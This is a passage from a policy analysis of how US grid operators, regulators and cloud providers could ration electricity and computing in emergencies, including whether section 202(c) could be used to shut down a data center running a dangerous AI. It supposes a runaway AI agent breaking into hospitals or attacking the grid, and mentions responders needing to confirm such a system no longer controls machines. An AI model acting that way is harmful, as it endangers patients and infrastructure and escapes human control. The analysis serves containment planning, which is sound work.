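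The electronics in wind and solar farms also disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019, and mandatory standards followed later. Data centers seem to be getting mandatory rules sooner, probably because the losses have been so large.

Ride-through rules would make a deliberate shutdown safer, since neighboring data centers would be less likely to disconnect from the grid when the voltage changed. But PJM's draft covers only how a data center reacts to a disturbance and doesn't limit how fast an owner may switch one off. PJM plans to develop such limits in early 2027, according to Egan and Choi. If officials ordered several gigawatts of computing to stop before then, the companies and PJM would have to agree on a safe rate over the phone.

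## Rationing electricity to data centers

In 2026 the US government repeatedly gave PJM emergency authority to move data centers onto their own generators during a shortage, to save electricity for homes and other customers. The computers would have kept running on generator power. Even so, these orders are probably the closest thing the United States has to a working procedure for directing the power use of many data centers at once. They have a trigger, a chain of command, exemptions and an expiry date, and most plans for stopping an AI system lack at least one of these.

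### What section 202(c) allows

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, applies in wartime or when the energy secretary determines that there is an emergency. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, from a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants, or from "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity the secretary judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

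Energy secretaries have mostly used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act on power companies, for example to make them sell electricity to California during its shortage in 2000 and to keep a Michigan coal plant open in 2025. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators authority over their customers' backup generators as well. PJM applied on January 26, and Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) that evening. The department had never issued an order of this kind before 2026, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2026).

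### The order of May 18, step by step

The second such order for PJM came in spring, when power plants usually close for maintenance. On Sunday, May 17, PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) warned of temperatures in the nineties and peak demand of about 135,000 MW, with 40,400 MW of power plants out of service. PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves on Monday, or about 4% of demand. It asked for an order by noon the next day.

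The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) authorized the grid operator PJM to require the use of backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites. PJM could do this through transmission owners, which run the high-voltage lines, and local distribution companies.

PJM needs these intermediaries because a data center is normally the utility's customer, not PJM's. Under PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), written for the January order, PJM contacts the transmission owners, who work with the local utilities, and the utilities contact the data centers. The transmission owners asked that messages go through each customer's usual account representative. That is sensible in a heat wave with two days' warning, but it is poorly suited to a sudden emergency late at night or on a weekend.

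PJM could use the backup generators only as a last resort. Grid operators have three levels of energy emergency alert. At level 1, all available power plants are committed and the operator is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet expected demand without emergency measures, but it still has the minimum reserves. At level 3, it is disconnecting customers or is about to. The order let PJM call on the backup generators just before declaring level 3, or during it. By then PJM would have called on every available power plant and on all the customers it pays to cut their use.

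The order exempted any generator serving "a critical reliability or backup need". Its examples included generators at military sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water treatment plants and gas pipelines. It isn't clear how the exemption applies to a commercial data center that runs a hospital's software. Under this order the software would keep running on the data center's generator, but if the same list were copied into an order to shut computers down, the hospital could lose the software.

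If PJM called on any generators, it had to send the department a list of them within a day. The order expired at 11:59 p.m. on May 20, and PJM had to apply for any renewal before then. Utilities and data centers could seek to recover their costs. Which data centers would run their generators depended on which part of the grid was short of power, so Wright didn't have to choose them.

The order left out some of what PJM requested, including language to "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers. Disconnection would make the data centers switch to backup power automatically. A utility could argue that disconnecting a data center is a way of carrying out the order, but a cautious one might phone the customer and wait for it to switch over.

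The procedure also has a weak check on compliance. PJM can move on to the warning that precedes blackouts once transmission owners report that "efforts have been made" to reach the data centers, and nobody has to confirm that the generators started. PJM would see demand fall if they did, but in a tight half hour it might not know which data centers had failed to respond.

### Did PJM ever call on the generators?

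The four sets of orders from January to July led to warnings on two days, but there is no public record of PJM directing any data center to run its generators under them.

| In force | Reason | Highest alert level for capacity | Generators called on under the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 to February 2 | Winter storm and cold | 1 | No |
| May 18 to 20 | Early heat, many plants closed for maintenance | At least 1 | None on record |
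| June 30 to July 7, including an extension | Heat and record demand | 2 | No; warnings on July 2 and 3 |
| July 14 to 21 | Heat | 1 | No |

PJM's review stated that it "did not need to implement the order" in January, as quoted in Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026). A separate order let power plants exceed their pollution permits, and 39 generating units ran above their limits for a total of 1,035 hours, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). In May, PJM instead used programs that pay customers to cut their electricity use, calling on customers around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area, Utility Dive reported.

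The closest call came on July 2, when demand reached a record 168,158 MW while breakdowns had taken 18,100 MW of power plants offline (Hanson, 2026). PJM's log (2026) shows how its response escalated. At 11:30 a.m. PJM called on customers who had agreed to cut their use with two hours' notice. It called on those with one hour's notice at 12:30 p.m. and those with 30 minutes' notice at 3:45 p.m. At 5:00 p.m. it declared level 2. At 5:32 p.m. it warned that large customers might have to switch to their generators and would need to be ready to do so within 15 minutes. At 5:36 p.m. it ordered every power plant in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas to full output.

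PJM lifted the generator warning at 8:20 p.m. without triggering the generators. It issued another the next evening, for Dominion's area only. In its *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026), PJM wrote that it had been "close to having to trigger" the generators, but would have had to do so only if certain further failures had happened.

Some backup generators probably did run that week under a different arrangement. PJM pays certain customers to reduce their demand, and PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) describes one group whose on-site generators have permits to run only after a level 2 alert. PJM called on that group on July 2 and July 3. On July 2, the hottest day of the year, demand response of all kinds supplied about 6,113 MW, by PJM's preliminary estimate. The emergency order served as a backup to these paid contracts.

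It's uncertain how much power the order could have added. Wright estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. According to Utility Dive, analysts at the research firm Capstone put it at only 9 gigawatts, some of it already in paid programs, and called the January orders "a political tactic". PJM's spokesman said at the time that PJM was still working out which customers had generators and how fast they could switch to them.

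About eight hours after the July 14 order expired, the faults in northern Virginia made data centers move about 4 gigawatts to backup power. That is almost half of Capstone's national figure of 9 gigawatts, from one utility's area, so Capstone's figure looks too low. But the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour, which did not test whether their generators and fuel supplies would last through a long heat wave.

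The department issued another emergency order for the region on August 21. Mark (2026), in *Federal government declares power grid emergency across 13 states and D.C*, reported a later order, covering October 13 to 16, that again allowed backup generation as a last resort.

### Could section 202(c) stop a dangerous AI system?

Suppose the agent in the Virginia example is breaking into hospitals and there is plenty of electricity. To act, the energy secretary would have to rely on the words "or other causes". The argument for this is that Congress listed several kinds of shortage and then deliberately left the list open, gave the secretary wide discretion, allowed orders without notice, and mentioned the public interest separately from the emergency. On this reading, a runaway AI is another cause, and the secretary could decide that the best "delivery" of electricity was to everyone except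 one data center. All the 2026 orders quoted here already include "other causes" in their findings.

I don't think courts would accept this, or rather, a court would have two good reasons not to.

The first reason is that every named cause concerns the supply of electricity, and judges usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind. The Energy Department's own regulations define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity. The 2026 orders don't help the secretary either, since each one cites "other causes" alongside an actual or expected shortage. The second reason is that the remedies in the section, which are connecting, generating, delivering, interchanging and transmitting, are all ways of getting electricity to people. The section doesn't mention switching off a customer's equipment or forbidding a customer to run a generator.

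A utility might obey a signed federal order anyway and leave the legal dispute for later, much as Anthropic did in June. But the agent would then run on backup power, which is what the orders to PJM were meant to achieve. To stop the computers, officials would also need the authority to keep the backup generators off, and section 202(c) doesn't give them that.

The secretary's authority is somewhat clearer if the agent is attacking the grid itself. If it has knocked out power plants, there is a real shortage, and the secretary can plainly use section 202(c) to restore supply. Section 215A, which Congress added to the act in 2015, also lets the secretary order emergency measures to protect the most important parts of the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. These orders can last up to 15 days at a time and can bind users of that infrastructure as well as its owners.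 Section 215A fits better, but it requires a "malicious act", which is an awkward term for something an AI system did without anyone telling it to. It also wouldn't cover the agent that attacks only hospitals.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM wanted a permanent rule because emergency orders last only days. Its July 2026 auction, which buys power plant capacity in advance, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for the year starting in June 2028. On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve a registry of large customers and a plan for reducing their demand. Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) describes both in detail.

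The registry would list the location, expected growth and backup generation of every site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. With this information, PJM's spokesman could have answered the question he couldn't answer in January. In a containment emergency, responders could also look up a building's backup power before trying to cut the building off.

Under PJM's proposal, starting in June 2027, new large customers that hadn't arranged new power supplies could still connect to the grid, but they would be the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM would divide the cut among its zones in proportion to how much of this demand each had. If one zone had 3,000 MW of it and another had 1,000 MW, an 800 MW shortage would mean cuts of 600 MW and 200 MW. States and local utilities would then choose which customers to cut. PJM proposed paying those customers for the reduction, according to Aton (2026),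 in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Federal law leaves retail electricity sales to the states, and most data centers are retail customers. FERC presumably saw discrimination because the scheme would treat identical neighboring data centers differently depending on when they connected and whether they had paid for a new power plant. It accepted two small parts of the plan (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026).

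There is a reasonable case for PJM's approach, since a customer that adds 500 MW of demand without adding supply makes a shortage more likely for everyone else, and it would know the terms before it built. But the ruling leaves the matter largely to the states, so the rules within PJM may differ from state to state. An operator with data centers in Virginia and Ohio could then have to follow two sets of instructions during the same heat wave.

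The shortage may be smaller than it looked. PJM had planned a special purchase of new capacity to fill the gap. By November it needed perhaps as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of data center growth, according to analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). Forecasts that can change this much in a few months are a poor basis for deciding years ahead whose power to cut.

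### Texas can disconnect them remotely

Texas had fewer jurisdictional problems because most of the state has its own grid and FERC doesn't regulate its electricity market. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to sites of 75 MW or more. If such a site connects after 2025, its utility must be able to curtail it during load shedding and must install any necessary equipment before the site connects. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

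ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can also act earlier. With reasonable notice, it can have the utility tell a large site to run its backup generators or use less power, provided the generators can carry at least half the site's demand. The law also sets up a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut demand when ERCOT expects a shortage.

The Texas law deals much better than the orders to PJM with a customer that doesn't respond. It also puts in place equipment that could disconnect a data center for other reasons. Using that equipment on a dangerous AI system would need a separate legal basis, since the law covers electricity emergencies.

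### How far can an AI cluster turn down?

Besides switching to diesel, a data center can use less of the grid's power by doing less computing. The best-documented trial of this took place in Phoenix in 2025, on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center. Software from Emerald AI, a startup, cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours while local demand was at its peak.

Users' jobs fell into groups according to how much delay was acceptable, from none to running at half speed. When the utility asked for a reduction, the software slowed or paused the jobs that could be delayed and left the urgent ones alone. It gradually lowered the cluster's demand and then gradually restored it, so that the recovery didn't cause a new peak.

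At 2 kilowatts per chip, the whole cluster would draw about half a megawatt, and the saving would be roughly 0.13 MW. PJM needed thousands of megawatts on July 2. If all 10 gigawatts of large computing sites on its grid could cut their power use by the same proportion, they would save 2,500 MW. A three-hour reduction would also have covered that evening's entire generator warning, but not the ten hours for which PJM kept some customers' reductions in place. It is unclear whether a gigawatt campus can match a small test cluster. Nvidia and its partners announced a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, partly to find out.

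Other evidence comes from companies that cut their electricity use for money. Google reduced its machine learning work during three grid events in 2024 for the utility in Omaha, but it has published little about the size of the reductions. Riot, a bitcoin miner in Texas, earned about $31.7 million in electricity credits in August 2023, when it cut its use by more than 95% at peak times. Mining is unusually easy to interrupt because no users are waiting for the results. Training a model is closer to mining than running a chatbot is, because a pause delays the result but doesn't turn users away.

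A 25% cut is no use for containment, but the same software could help an operator gradually shut down several large sites.

### Japan in 2011 and Britain in 1974

Two older schemes rationed electricity across whole economies, one by capping peak use and the other by limiting the days on which businesses could use power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Tokyo's electric utility first used rolling blackouts, which disrupted trains, factories and clinics. For the summer, the Japanese government replaced them with a legal requirement that large customers in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions keep their peak use 15% below the previous summer's on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. In Britain, a coal miners' overtime ban led the government to restrict most businesses to three consecutive days of electricity a week from January 1 until early March 1974.

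| | Japan, summer 2011 | Britain, early 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 15% below the previous summer's peak | Electricity on three set days a week |
| Who got easier terms | Hospitals and other vital services; smaller cuts for some data centers and other round-the-clock users | Essential services; continuous industrial processes could run all week at 65% of normal use |
| How officials could check | Meters that recorded use by time of day; fines of up to 1 million yen for deliberate violations | Mostly by seeing who was open, since ordinary meters recorded only total use; violations were a crime |
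| Result | Peak demand in Tokyo's region fell 18%, from 59,990 to 49,220 MW | Coal stocks lasted longer than the government had feared; output fell much less than working days |

Japan's result was partly due to a cooler summer, a weaker economy and voluntary saving by households, but its 15% rule still seems a better model than Britain's. Companies could decide for themselves what to turn off, and those with several sites could pool their targets, cutting more at one and less at another. Carmakers moved work to the weekend. The British rule was simpler to announce and police, but it treated a bakery and an office alike, and it was so unsuitable for furnaces and chemical plants that the government gave them a percentage limit instead.

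Like the furnaces, data centers can't close from Thursday to Sunday, but a cloud provider could probably cut its electricity use by 15% in the afternoon if it knew in advance which jobs could wait. Pooling would also suit a cloud provider, since it could move work to a region with spare power.

Japan's method also depended on measuring the right thing. The utility's meter is enough when the aim is to save grid electricity, because a data center that meets its target by burning diesel has done what the government wanted. To free or stop computing capacity, officials would instead need readings from the power supply to the racks, or the provider's own records of which chips were in use.

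## Moving computing capacity to essential users

Officials who ration electricity can let each data center decide what to turn off. But when computing capacity itself runs short, someone has to decide whose work keeps running, and almost no one has done this in advance. The best model is the telephone network, where the US government ranks emergency users before a disaster. Computing has one precedent, a volunteer consortium that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers in 2020. It led to a proposal for a national computing reserve.

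### How the telephone network ranks its users

Three US telecommunications programs give priority to emergency users. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) covers landline calls. A subscriber enters a personal identification number to mark a call as a priority, and 98% of these calls get through, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS)*. The Wireless Priority Service (WPS) covers cell phones. A subscriber dials *272 before the number, and CISA's *Wireless Priority Service (WPS)* reports a 95% success rate. Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) determines which circuits a phone company installs or repairs first.

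People qualify for GETS and WPS because of the job they do in an emergency. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Eligibility* lists staff of governments at every level, of companies that run critical infrastructure, and of some nonprofits. Seniority isn't required, since CISA (2023) counts field operators as well as chief executives among an organization's essential personnel. CISA fact sheets report more than 375,000 GETS users (*Government Emergency Telecommunications Service*, 2019) and more than 155,000 WPS users (*Wireless Priority Service*, 2019).

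The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defines five priority levels for the Wireless Priority Service in *Appendix B to Part 64*. The president, governors and mayors are at level 1, the highest, along with a few technicians who repair the wireless network. Disaster managers and military commanders are at level 2, and police, firefighters and hospital staff are at level 3. Utilities, transportation and financial services are at level 4, and people who run shelters or assess damage are at level 5. The FCC chose these levels mainly for the first 24 to 72 hours of an emergency.

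TSP is the most detailed of the three and the closest to what computing needs. Under the FCC's *Appendix A to Part 64*, a hospital that wants priority for a circuit normally finds a federal agency to sponsor its request, and the Department of Homeland Security then assigns a level from 1 to 5. Hospitals, police and utilities get level 3, 4 or 5, while food distribution and the financial system get 4 or 5. Another level, E, is for new circuits that users need immediately. It expires after 30 days unless the department extends it, and the other levels expire after three years unless the user justifies them again.

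If a phone company has no spare circuit for an emergency request or a priority repair, it can take one from an ordinary customer without asking. If that isn't enough, it can take circuits from priority users, starting with the lowest level. The company must do its best to tell those customers why they lost service and for how long. It must also keep a reasonable number of lines open to the public.

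These programs have seen heavy use. Callers jammed the networks in New York and Washington on September 11, 2001, and the White House ordered a wireless priority service soon afterward. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was harder for the programs to handle because it knocked out more than three million phone lines and over 1,000 cell sites. Priority moves a call to the front of the line, but it can't connect a call through equipment that has failed. CISA's success rates are overall figures, so they don't show how well the services work in the worst disasters.

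### What carries over to computing

A computing plan could copy most of TSP's administration: advance enrollment, a sponsor who vouches for the user, expiry dates, notice to displaced customers and a minimum share for the public. Just as TSP ranks individual circuits instead of whole organizations, the plan could rank individual pieces of software, so that a hospital's patient records system got priority but its marketing software didn't.

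The biggest difference is how soon capacity becomes free. If a cell site can carry 100 calls and the average call lasts three minutes, a place opens up every 1.8 seconds. A priority caller can take the next one, which is why CISA can promise that neither calling service cuts off calls in progress. (The FCC's wireless rule allows, but doesn't require, carriers to interrupt or degrade other calls, except those to 911.) If 100 customers rent a cluster on one-year contracts, a place opens up about every four days. Priority in computing is therefore little use in an emergency unless the provider can interrupt existing customers.

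A phone call takes up one line no matter who makes it, so ranking the president first leaves almost as many lines for everyone else. But a government laboratory could use nearly any number of chips. If it ranked first and had no limit, a hospital ranked second might get none. A computing plan would need to set a maximum amount for each user as well as a rank.

The legal basis is weaker too. Phone companies must offer TSP for traditional voice service but can choose whether to offer it for data, video and internet calls. No similar rule requires a cloud provider to rank its customers, although the Defense Production Act could force it to accept a particular government order.

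### The supercomputer consortium of 2020

On March 17, 2020, IBM took the White House a proposal to pool the country's supercomputers for research on COVID-19. The president announced a consortium to do this on March 22. The first research proposal arrived two days later, and the first project started on March 26. *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the source for these dates, is an account by the consortium's organizers.

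The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, several national laboratories and two universities. They offered more than 300 petaflops of computing power (one petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second). Within months the consortium had 43 members, whose computers provided over 600 petaflops and included about 50,000 graphics chips.

Members donated their capacity without signing a formal agreement with one another. Instead, they accepted a short statement that they would take part at their own risk and wouldn't hold each other liable. The organizers also saved time by using a system that the National Science Foundation already used to handle nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year.

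Scientists first reviewed each proposal's potential benefit, technical feasibility and need for a supercomputer, along with the team's experience and computing needs. A second committee, of the computers' owners, then matched the approved projects to machines. Researchers still had to sign up with the machine's owner, which typically took a day or two. The consortium reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects.

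Some of the results were useful. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three existing drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells. Two of the compounds it found had reached clinical trials by the time the organizers wrote. Researchers at Duke University modeled how several patients could share one ventilator and used the work to apply for emergency authorization. Another team forecast hospital demand for California.

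But Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did worst, partly because those teams had less experience with supercomputers, couldn't easily get patient data and had few links to the people treating patients. The consortium also supported only work that researchers could publish openly, which excluded much of what drug companies do.

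This is good evidence that owners can hand over a lot of computing capacity within days when they want to, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in an emergency if they didn't want to. It is also easier to find capacity for research than for a running service such as a hospital's records system, because a simulation can be delayed.

Diverting the consortium's computers delayed other users' research, as the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges. Nobody knows exactly how much capacity went where, because the organizers had no time to connect the members' machines to a common accounting system.

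### What became of the computing reserve

The council's document proposed making the arrangement permanent. It modeled the reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of commercial aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis. A program office would write rules for activating and ending the reserve, sign agreements with computer owners in advance and run at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation.

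The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year, but the computers would cost far more. The council estimated that agencies would need 20% more capacity than they normally use. Agencies would use the extra capacity for ordinary work between emergencies. An agency that normally needed 1,000 chips would buy 1,200, and in a crisis would give up at least 200 of them, and possibly many more.

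In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed how the National Strategic Computing Reserve might respond to a huge leak of liquefied natural gas and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The participants hadn't settled how serious a disaster should be to activate it, or whether it should support only research or also immediate tasks such as planning evacuations. They considered legal authority the main obstacle. Engineers could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but an agency might need months to get permission to share its computers, even in a crisis.

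Both scenarios assumed that the computers were still working. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had warned the council three years earlier that a crisis might also disrupt the reserve's own machines.

The reserve has a pilot office within NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The latest activity on the office's page is a workshop in March 2025. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah, which hosts the workshop's website, still describes what the reserve "will be". Five years after the proposal, there is no sign that anyone could activate the reserve immediately.

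In 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a more military version of the idea. He asked Congress for a dedicated supply of chips, data centers and staff under government control, comparing it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (Lehane (2026)). OpenAI would benefit because it sells models that could run there. Unlike oil, chips become less useful over ten years in storage, which Lehane partly recognizes by asking for "refreshable" capacity.

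The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank, proposed a military reserve of computing capacity based on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. It reported that during the first 38 days of a US operation, the number of tokens a military targeting system processed each day rose 4,425%, to about 45 times the earlier level. A 20% reserve could not cover such an increase, though borrowing commercial chips might. The Pentagon has also asked for money to build its own secure AI data centers, according to DefenseScoop. These plans would mainly help the armed forces, and a hospital that lost its cloud provider would still need another source of computing capacity.

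### The Gulf data centers hit in March 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Businesses, banks and government bodies relied on the affected services. About 60 cloud services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Careem, a ride and food delivery app that millions of UAE residents use, also went down, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

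Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a building through failover, switching work to other machines when the usual ones fail. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers. Customers who spread their software across the UAE region's three zones could expect it to keep running if one zone failed, but the attack disrupted two. Bahrain, the obvious nearby alternative, was damaged at the same time, so plans made for a single random failure were inadequate.

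*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that Amazon told customers to back up their data and move their workloads to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. Amazon also warned of a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that on April 30 the Bahrain and UAE regions still couldn't support customers' applications, and that full recovery could take nearly half a year. Priority plans made for the first 72 hours would have expired long before full recovery.

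Iran said it hit the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Whether or not that was the real reason, it is a reason not to rely on a reserve that mixes military and civilian work in the same commercial buildings, because calling up the reserve could make a hospital's data center a target.

### Why work can't simply move

Failover needs spare machines. In a region with three equal zones, two can take over the work of the third only if all three normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. For one zone to take over from the other two, the limit would be one-third. Keeping capacity idle is expensive for ordinary servers and much worse for AI chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found in May that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on AI computing and would probably remain so for at least a year. Companies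 that can't get enough chips for their paying customers are unlikely to leave many idle.

Customers can move to another site quickly only if their data is already there. Copying a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) at 10 gigabits per second takes more than nine days, and copying is impossible once the original site loses power. Customers with an up-to-date copy elsewhere may be back within minutes. Those whose last copy is a week old have to decide whether to resume with old data, which may be no better than none for a customer such as a bank.

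Sometimes the law forbids users from moving their data. The UAE's 2019 law on health data bars hospitals from storing or transferring patient records abroad, with some exceptions, so a hospital would have had difficulty following Amazon's advice to move to Europe. Governments can write emergency exceptions in advance. Ukraine changed its rules about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 to let government data move to commercial clouds, and Amazon then helped transfer more than 10 petabytes of data.

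The chips must suit the software too. A program written for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of changes and testing before it runs properly on Google's. Even chips of the right type can be unusable if they are spread across too many servers. For example, twenty servers with four free chips each have 80 free chips in total, but they can't run a single copy of a model that needs all eight chips in a server.

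### When essential users depend on the stopped model

In a containment emergency, essential users may lose service even if the hardware still works, because they rely on the model that responders have stopped. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, some organizations that run critical infrastructure waited two weeks to get one of them back, and more chips would not have helped them.

Competitors may not have enough spare capacity to take on the customers of a developer that has to stop. Suppose one developer handles half of all demand, its rivals handle the rest, and everyone runs at 85% of capacity. If that developer stops, its rivals can take on only about 18% of its customers' work, while its own chips sit idle.

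A rival could in principle run its own model on those idle chips. It would have to put its model weights on a competitor's computers, and responders would have to be sure that the dangerous system no longer controlled those computers. After the July incident, a careful rival would want the machines wiped first. That could take days, so using the chips this way would help more to shorten a long outage than to get through the first night.

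Hospitals and utilities can better protect themselves by testing a second model in advance, preferably from a different developer and on a different cloud. They don't need a backup model for tasks that staff can do by hand. Doctors can type their own notes for a week, though more slowly, but a utility may have no staff left who can do manually what its software does every few seconds. A good ranking of essential users would therefore consider whether each user has a manual fallback as well as how important the user is.

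### Sharing 600 units among users who need 1,000

Suppose a country has 1,000 units of computing capacity, all in use, and an attack leaves it with 600. Emergency and health services need 150 units, payments and utilities 200, and cyber defense 100. Other businesses need 350, and training new AI models takes 200.

Serving the first three groups in full uses 450 units. The remaining 150 go to other businesses, which get 43% of what they need, and training gets nothing. Putting training last is reasonable because a training run can resume later from a checkpoint.

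This assumes that every unit can do every job. Suppose instead that 400 of the surviving units are type A chips and 200 are type B. Software for the first three groups runs only on type A, while other businesses can use either type.

| Group | Normal need | All chips interchangeable | Essential software needs type A | Half of cyber defense can use type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and health | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
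| Payments and utilities | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cyber defense | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Other business | 350 | 150 (43%) | 200 (57%) | 150 (43%) |
| Training | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With incompatible chips, cyber defenders get only half of what they need, possibly during a cyberattack, while lower-ranked businesses do better than before. Changing the ranking would only move the shortage to another essential group, because the users at the top of the list can't use type B chips.

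Preparing a small amount of software does fix the problem. If 50 units' worth of cyber defense work, a ninth of the essential work, can also run on type B chips, the original answer holds again. However, the converted software may run more slowly. At half speed it would need 100 type B units instead of 50, leaving other businesses with 100, or 29% of their need.

Serving the top groups in full may also be wrong. If they could manage with 10% less, for example by postponing reports and routine scans, they would free 45 units and raise other businesses from 43% to 56%. "Other business" also includes supermarkets' delivery systems and pharmacies' stock control. TSP rightly gives food distribution a priority level, and a shortage lasting months would make more of these businesses essential.

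### Who should do the ranking?

Cloud providers can act fastest, and they know which customers share which machines. But they generally don't know what their customers' software is for, and they have a financial reason to protect their largest customers. Government officials have a better claim to decide whether hospitals come before banks, but they know little about which servers run which software, and they could favor their friends.

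TSP divides the work sensibly among four parties. The user identifies the circuit, a sponsoring agency checks the need, Homeland Security assigns the priority level, and the phone company carries it out. Users can appeal to the department within 30 days and then to the FCC. For computing, health officials could sponsor hospitals and financial regulators could sponsor payment systems, with one agency setting the levels and the maximum amounts of capacity. The cloud provider would then apply a list it already had. Users would need to settle their rank, including any appeals, when they enroll rather than during a disaster.

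People would argue more about the maximum amounts than about the ranks. If the first three groups in the example exaggerated their needs by 20%, they would claim 540 units, and other businesses would get 17% of their need instead of 43%. Usage records would expose much of the exaggeration, as would an annual exercise in which each group had to run on the minimum it had claimed.

### Who pays the customers who lose out?

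Existing schemes differ in who pays. GETS and WPS are free to subscribers, according to InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies, though the FCC's rules allow carriers to charge for WPS. TSP users pay the authorized costs of their priority service, and the rule entitles displaced customers to an explanation but not to compensation. The 2020 consortium relied on donations. After the Gulf attacks, Amazon suspended billing, so customers didn't pay for machines they couldn't use, but this didn't make up for their lost sales.

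A fair compensation scheme would distinguish customers whose machines were destroyed from those whose working machines officials took. Suppose the attack in the example destroyed 40% of each group's capacity. Without reallocation, other businesses would have kept 210 units and training 120. Officials take 60 units from the businesses and all 120 from training to replace the 180 that the essential groups lost. Under this scheme, the public would owe compensation for the 180 units taken, not for all 400 destroyed. If a unit is 100 chips and each chip rents for $3 an hour, the compensation comes to about $1.3 million a day.

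Compensating users who lose computing capacity is easier for rent than for lost sales. A small online shop might rent $500 of computing a day and lose $50,000 in sales without it. Paying for all such losses would be extremely expensive and would invite inflated claims, but paying only the rent would leave the shop to bear most of the cost of moving its capacity to a hospital. Governments could reasonably pay the rent automatically and offer hardship payments to small businesses after a few days.

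Providers could avoid some of these disputes by paying customers in advance for the right to interrupt them, as PJM does with electricity. Keeping 10,000 chips idle for emergencies would cost about $263 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. Giving customers a 20% discount to use those chips until an emergency would cost about $53 million. AI developers with long training runs are the obvious candidates. The provider would have to buy these rights in several regions and for each type of chip. Otherwise it might free 200 units of type B when the cyber defenders need type A.

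## False orders and political misuse

If cloud providers and utilities will cut off a customer within minutes of an official order, an impostor can try to forge one. A government can also issue a genuine order to silence its opponents, and officials can threaten a company with one to win a concession or help its rivals. These dangers need different safeguards. For example, a secure channel keeps out impostors but doesn't prevent a minister from ordering the shutdown of a newspaper's servers.

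AI law offers little guidance. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may resume. The best evidence about misuse therefore comes from telephone networks, the internet and military purchasing.

### How the US switches off cell phone networks

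In July 2005, suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. US authorities feared a similar attack in New York and had cell service shut off in four road tunnels there. They told neither the phone companies nor the public beforehand, which caused disorder at a time when people badly needed their phones, according to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC).

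The precaution would not have stopped a repeat of the London attack, because those bombers detonated their bombs by hand. Ten years later, a federal appeals court opinion still described the bombs as set off remotely by phone. People who order an emergency shutdown may misunderstand the threat, and the misunderstanding can last for years.

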